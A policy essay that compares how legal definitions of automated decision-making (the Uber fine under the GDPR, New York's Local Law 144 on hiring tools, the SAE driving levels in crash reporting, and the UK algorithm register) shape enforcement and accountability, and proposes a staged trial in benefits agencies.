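Uber called the fine disproportionate. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding. Uber also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, a figure that excludes temporary suspensions and other years. The authority has not published its own total. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber's statement that the authority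 had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

The GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions has applied since May 2018, so according to the authority's findings, Uber violated it for about four years. The European Data Protection Board confirms that Uber eventually stopped, but the fine cannot have caused this because it came years later. The prospect of a fine may have influenced Uber, since CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the drivers' complaint to 2020. Other drivers' lawsuits at the time and ordinary business reasons may also have influenced it.

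The record came mainly from drivers who had lost their income. If they had not known where to complain, or had not found an organisation to complain for them, the regulators might never have investigated. The benefits agency could not count on claimants to do the same, because someone whose claim has failed cannot see whether an official read the letter.

The sanction may also be reduced or overturned. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Uber is still contesting two earlier fines from the same authority, and that companies have overturned or are challenging almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. Any money Uber pays will go to the Dutch state, so the drivers have to seek compensation separately. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a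 class action.

### What the fine leaves open about "meaningful" review

CNIL explains that the Dutch authority classed the deactivations as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". By the Dutch regulator's account there was no reviewer, so nobody had to decide whether a reviewer had enough time, training or authority. The fine therefore does not show how much a person must do for a decision to count as human, and it offers little guidance to an agency whose officials sign files without reading them.

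PPC Land reports that, under the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025, human assessors should have real authority to overrule an algorithm and should use that authority when the case warrants. The Uber case could be decided without applying that standard.

An earlier case involving Uber did examine human review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software flagged possible fraud and two members of its risk team then made the final decision, following protocols that required them to look at other facts. As Uber described it, this was a better process than the benefits agency's, where a single official signs.

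The court found the paper process insufficient. For three of the drivers, it found that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decision, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the court's view that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible.

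Uber's employees may have studied all four files with equal care, but only the interview left evidence that the court could assess. The ICO's draft criteria in Britain do not require a conversation with the person affected, so an official could satisfy them by reading the whole letter. If a claimant later challenged the decision, a log of what the official read would give the agency evidence much like the interview gave Uber.

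Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop". The phrase did not protect Uber because the judges asked what the person had done. The court also ordered Uber to give drivers information about the automated decisions. Well before the 2026 fine, a lower court imposed penalties on Uber for failing to comply in two drivers' cases. The drivers' union, ADCU, puts these penalties at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. They were for withholding information, not for the deactivations themselves.

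Both outcomes depended on a legal definition, but not one that Uber's engineers, its risk team and the judges had agreed on. Without the rule about solely automated decisions, there would have been no violation. The judges applied their own reading of that rule after the event, and Uber's staff had evidently worked with a different one.

### New York's definition of a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

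New York City's AI hiring law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Earlier drafts would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The city's rules narrow the law further. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer falls under the law if it relies exclusively on the tool's output, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence supported.

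Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool as well as on what the tool does. If an employer gives a candidate's automated score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and the CV 30%, the law applies because the score outweighs each of the others. If the employer merges the interview and the CV into a single "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the law arguably no longer applies, although every candidate gets the same total. An outsider who never sees the weights cannot tell which version the employer uses.

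For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had published an audit, and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The researchers warn against concluding that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have put the audit where nobody could find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University's students, so it provides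 little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told candidates that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently unaware that the law can still apply to such employers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) likewise reports that the city's strict definition led most employers to decide the law did not cover them.

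The law changed some employers' conduct, though perhaps not always as its drafters hoped. One respondent used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers avoiding the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Their candidates no longer face a biased algorithm, but the recruiters who assess them may also be biased, and no law requires anyone to audit recruiters.

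The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. They report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's ratio is 0.67. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and some said that clients had paid for audits and then not published them. Employers had a reason to withhold poor results, because a rejected candidate could use them in a discrimination case.

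### What the comptroller's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

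This unplanned comparison showed that two groups of officials read audits differently even though they were applying the same definition in the same law. The auditors found 17 potential violations, while the other group found one. Some of the 17 might not survive an investigation, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. Neither group was therefore likely to catch an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to it. The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department. Someone on the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

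The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but it would not research why it received so few complaints or set up a process to look for unreported violations. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the auditors concluded that the department could look for violations proactively and rarely did.

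Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that the department has more money and staff under Sam Levine, who became commissioner this year, and tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. This warning covers the department's work in general and is not evidence of penalties under Local Law 144. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

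Weak enforcement and a loose definition could each explain why so few audits appeared, and the evidence does not distinguish between them. With enough staff, the department might have required employers to disclose their weights and found that many were covered. If the definition had applied to every tool that scores candidates, even a student searching online would have had reason to find a missing audit suspicious.

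### Driving levels and crash reports

Engineers and regulators have been more successful in sharing a vocabulary for driving automation. SAE International, an engineers' association, published a scale of six levels in 2014. At Levels 0 and 1, the driver does all or most of the work. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system can bring the car to safety without the driver's help, but only within permitted conditions, such as one city. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere.

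The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, had its own scale from 2013 but adopted SAE's in 2016. In June 2021 it ordered more than 100 companies to report certain crashes, which it defined using SAE's levels. The order covered Level 2 systems and "automated driving systems", meaning Levels 3 to 5. A company had to report a crash if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

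The 30-second rule was important because in some of the Tesla crashes NHTSA was investigating, the driver-assistance system had switched itself off less than a second before impact. If the order had covered only crashes in which the system was active at impact, those crashes would have been left out of the data, and a manufacturer could truthfully have said that the driver was in control.

The level also determined how much the regulator learned about crashes. Under the original order, the company behind a Level 4 taxi had to include even an injury-free scrape with a parked van in a monthly report. The maker of a Level 2 car had to report only more serious crashes, such as those in which someone went to hospital, an airbag inflated or a vehicle needed towing. After a revision in 2025, a tow by itself no longer made a Level 2 crash reportable.

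By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and another 130 involving automated driving systems. NHTSA warned against using the totals to rank manufacturers. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while another manufacturer may hear about a crash only if the customer complains. The figures also left out how far each system had driven, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from them. Companies could withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla did so routinely.

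Even so, the reports gave NHTSA cases to pursue. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Crash reports also contributed to a longer investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which ended with a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. But NHTSA had opened that investigation in August 2021, after learning of 11 crashes at emergency scenes, and it used other evidence too. NHTSA already had the power to investigate defects and might have obtained the recall without the order. It later investigated whether the recall had worked, after more crashes in cars that had received the recall update.

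The clearest sanction was for leaving facts out of crash reports. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, so the federal reporting order was not the only way to hold the company to account, but it made the omission itself punishable.

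### How companies choose their level

SAE presents its levels of driving automation as descriptions, not as judgements about safety or law, so a higher level does not mean a safer system. The level depends largely on what the developer designed the feature to do, so companies classify their own products.

Tesla used this in California, where the rules for testing autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3. It told state officials that the city-driving feature it sold as "Full Self-Driving" was a Level 2 system, meaning one that assists a human driver, because the driver had to supervise it. Tesla therefore did not file the test-driving reports that other companies had to file, even though the feature's name suggested to customers that the car drove itself.

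The legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman argue that a company cannot lower a system's level just by putting a supervising driver behind the wheel. On their reading of the SAE standard, if the developer intends the feature to drive unaided one day, it already belongs at a higher level while people test it. Tesla could reply that the version on the road does need a driver, and that calling it Level 4 would encourage people to look away. A regulator that adopts the scale has to decide whether the level should depend on what the system is designed to do eventually or on what it can do now.

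The levels of driving automation have not settled who pays after a crash. In August 2025 a Florida jury decided a case over a 2019 collision in which a driver using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had reached for a dropped phone. The car killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver is supposed to supervise a Level 2 system, and the jury held the driver 67% responsible. It assigned the other 33% to Tesla and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Product liability law let the jury consider whether the car and its marketing had been reasonable, so the Level 2 label did not shift all the responsibility to the driver.

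A comparable scale for the benefits agency might class a system as "advisory" if an official signs each decision. If advisory systems had lighter reporting duties, the vendor and the agency would both have a reason to keep the signature, even if the official read very little. A contract that makes every confirmed wrongful recommendation reportable avoids this problem.

### What governments put in their registers

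A public register of algorithms is supposed to let outsiders see which systems a government uses. Britain's version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, dates from 2021 and became compulsory for central government departments in early 2024. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or have a "significant influence" on a decision that affects the public. It allows exemptions for reasons such as national security.

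"Significant influence" raises the same difficulty as "substantially assist" in New York. An official who believes a tool only supports decisions may see no need to publish anything. The benefits agency's system should qualify, since it recommends refusing people money, but a manager could point to the clinician and the official and call its influence modest.

In November 2024, months after the standard became compulsory, the register contained only nine records. Departments published 14 more in December, following press criticism, and a parliamentary committee counted 33 by January 2025. A National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 had found that 32 of 87 government bodies were using AI. The survey and the register cannot be compared directly, because the survey included internal tools that the register does not cover and the register included a few local bodies. Readers again could not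 tell whether a tool missing from the register was exempt or a department had failed to report it.

Publication sped up without any change in the definition, so slow administration and a lack of penalties probably explain much of why so little was published at first. The definition's scope still determined which programs could eventually appear. It seems reasonable that a department could comply fully while leaving out a program that sorts its internal post, but not that it could also leave out one that summarises medical letters for officials.

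Canada provides a clearer contrast because its federal government has used two definitions. Since 2020 departments have had to publish an impact assessment for new systems that assist or replace a person's judgement in administrative decisions. By spring 2024 they had published fewer than 20, while university researchers had used other sources to find nearly 300 government uses of AI. In November 2025 the government released a register of AI systems in general, which listed more than 400. The counts come from different dates, but much of the gap exists because most government AI systems do not help to make administrative decisions. A minister could cite either figure, depending on whether the government wanted to appear cautious or modern.

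New York City has a similar list of its agencies' tools. City & State (2026) reports criticism that the list relies on agencies to report their own systems. It also quotes a city spokesperson who said the March 2026 edition documented a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies used more tools, reported them more carefully, or both.

A long register does not by itself make anyone answer for harm. In 2020, before the register existed, a court case begun by campaigners led Britain's Home Office to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applications. A published record might have let the campaigners find the algorithm sooner, but they would still have needed a lawyer, a court and an argument that it was unlawful.

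### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Duty | Change in conduct | Record | Correction or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | No solely automated decisions with serious effects, since 2018 | Uber stopped, but only after about four years | Drivers' complaints and the authority's investigation | A large fine, now under appeal; no compensation so far |
| Local Law 144 | Audit and disclose covered hiring tools | Some employers published audits; others avoided the tools | 18 published audits among 391 employers | Rare enforcement in the first two years |
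| SAE levels | Report certain crashes | Companies filed reports; any effect on safe driving is unknown | Hundreds of reports in the first year | Investigations, a contribution to a recall, and a penalty for incomplete reports |
| UK register | Publish records of significant tools | Departments began slowly, then published more | 33 records by January 2025 | No penalty for failing to publish |

The two definitions that led to sanctions depended, at least in these cases, on facts that an investigator could check, such as whether somebody reviewed a deactivation or whether a car's data showed a system running in the last 30 seconds. The definitions in Local Law 144 and the British register depend on how much weight a tool's output has in someone's reasoning, and the organisation with the duty is the first to judge that. Agencies writing their own definitions would do well to prefer checkable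 facts, although people can satisfy these mechanically, as an official does who opens the letter without reading it.

This pattern comes from only four cases, which also differ in enforcement. Data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and NHTSA can press manufacturers to recall millions of cars. New York's department has much smaller penalties and waited for complaints that rarely reached it. If the city had enforced its law with the Dutch authority's powers, its definition might have looked adequate.

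Only the SAE levels come close to being a definition that several professions accept and apply alike, and even they are shared mainly by engineers and regulators. Drivers misunderstand them, marketing departments work around them, and juries do not have to follow them. In the other cases, one institution wrote a definition and everyone else interpreted it. No study has isolated what happens to accountability when engineers, clinicians, officials and judges adopt the same definition while the law, the penalties and the enforcement budget stay the same.

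Several benefits agencies could test whether common definitions change who answers for harm by introducing them in some offices before others, in random order, while every office kept the same contract, logs and complaints procedure. Researchers would have to measure events that do not depend on the wording, such as whether someone reopened the claim, who paid the arrears and legal costs, and whether the vendor changed its system. They could not rely on counts of "errors" before and after, because the new definition would change what staff record.

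Collecting enough successful appeals would be difficult. Suppose vendors now correct the cause of 30% of them within 60 days. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 45%, researchers would need about 160 successful appeals under each arrangement, or 320 in total, and more if offices differ widely. The agency in the example has 50 a year, so it would take more than six years to supply that many. At least six agencies of its size would have to take part to produce results within about a year.
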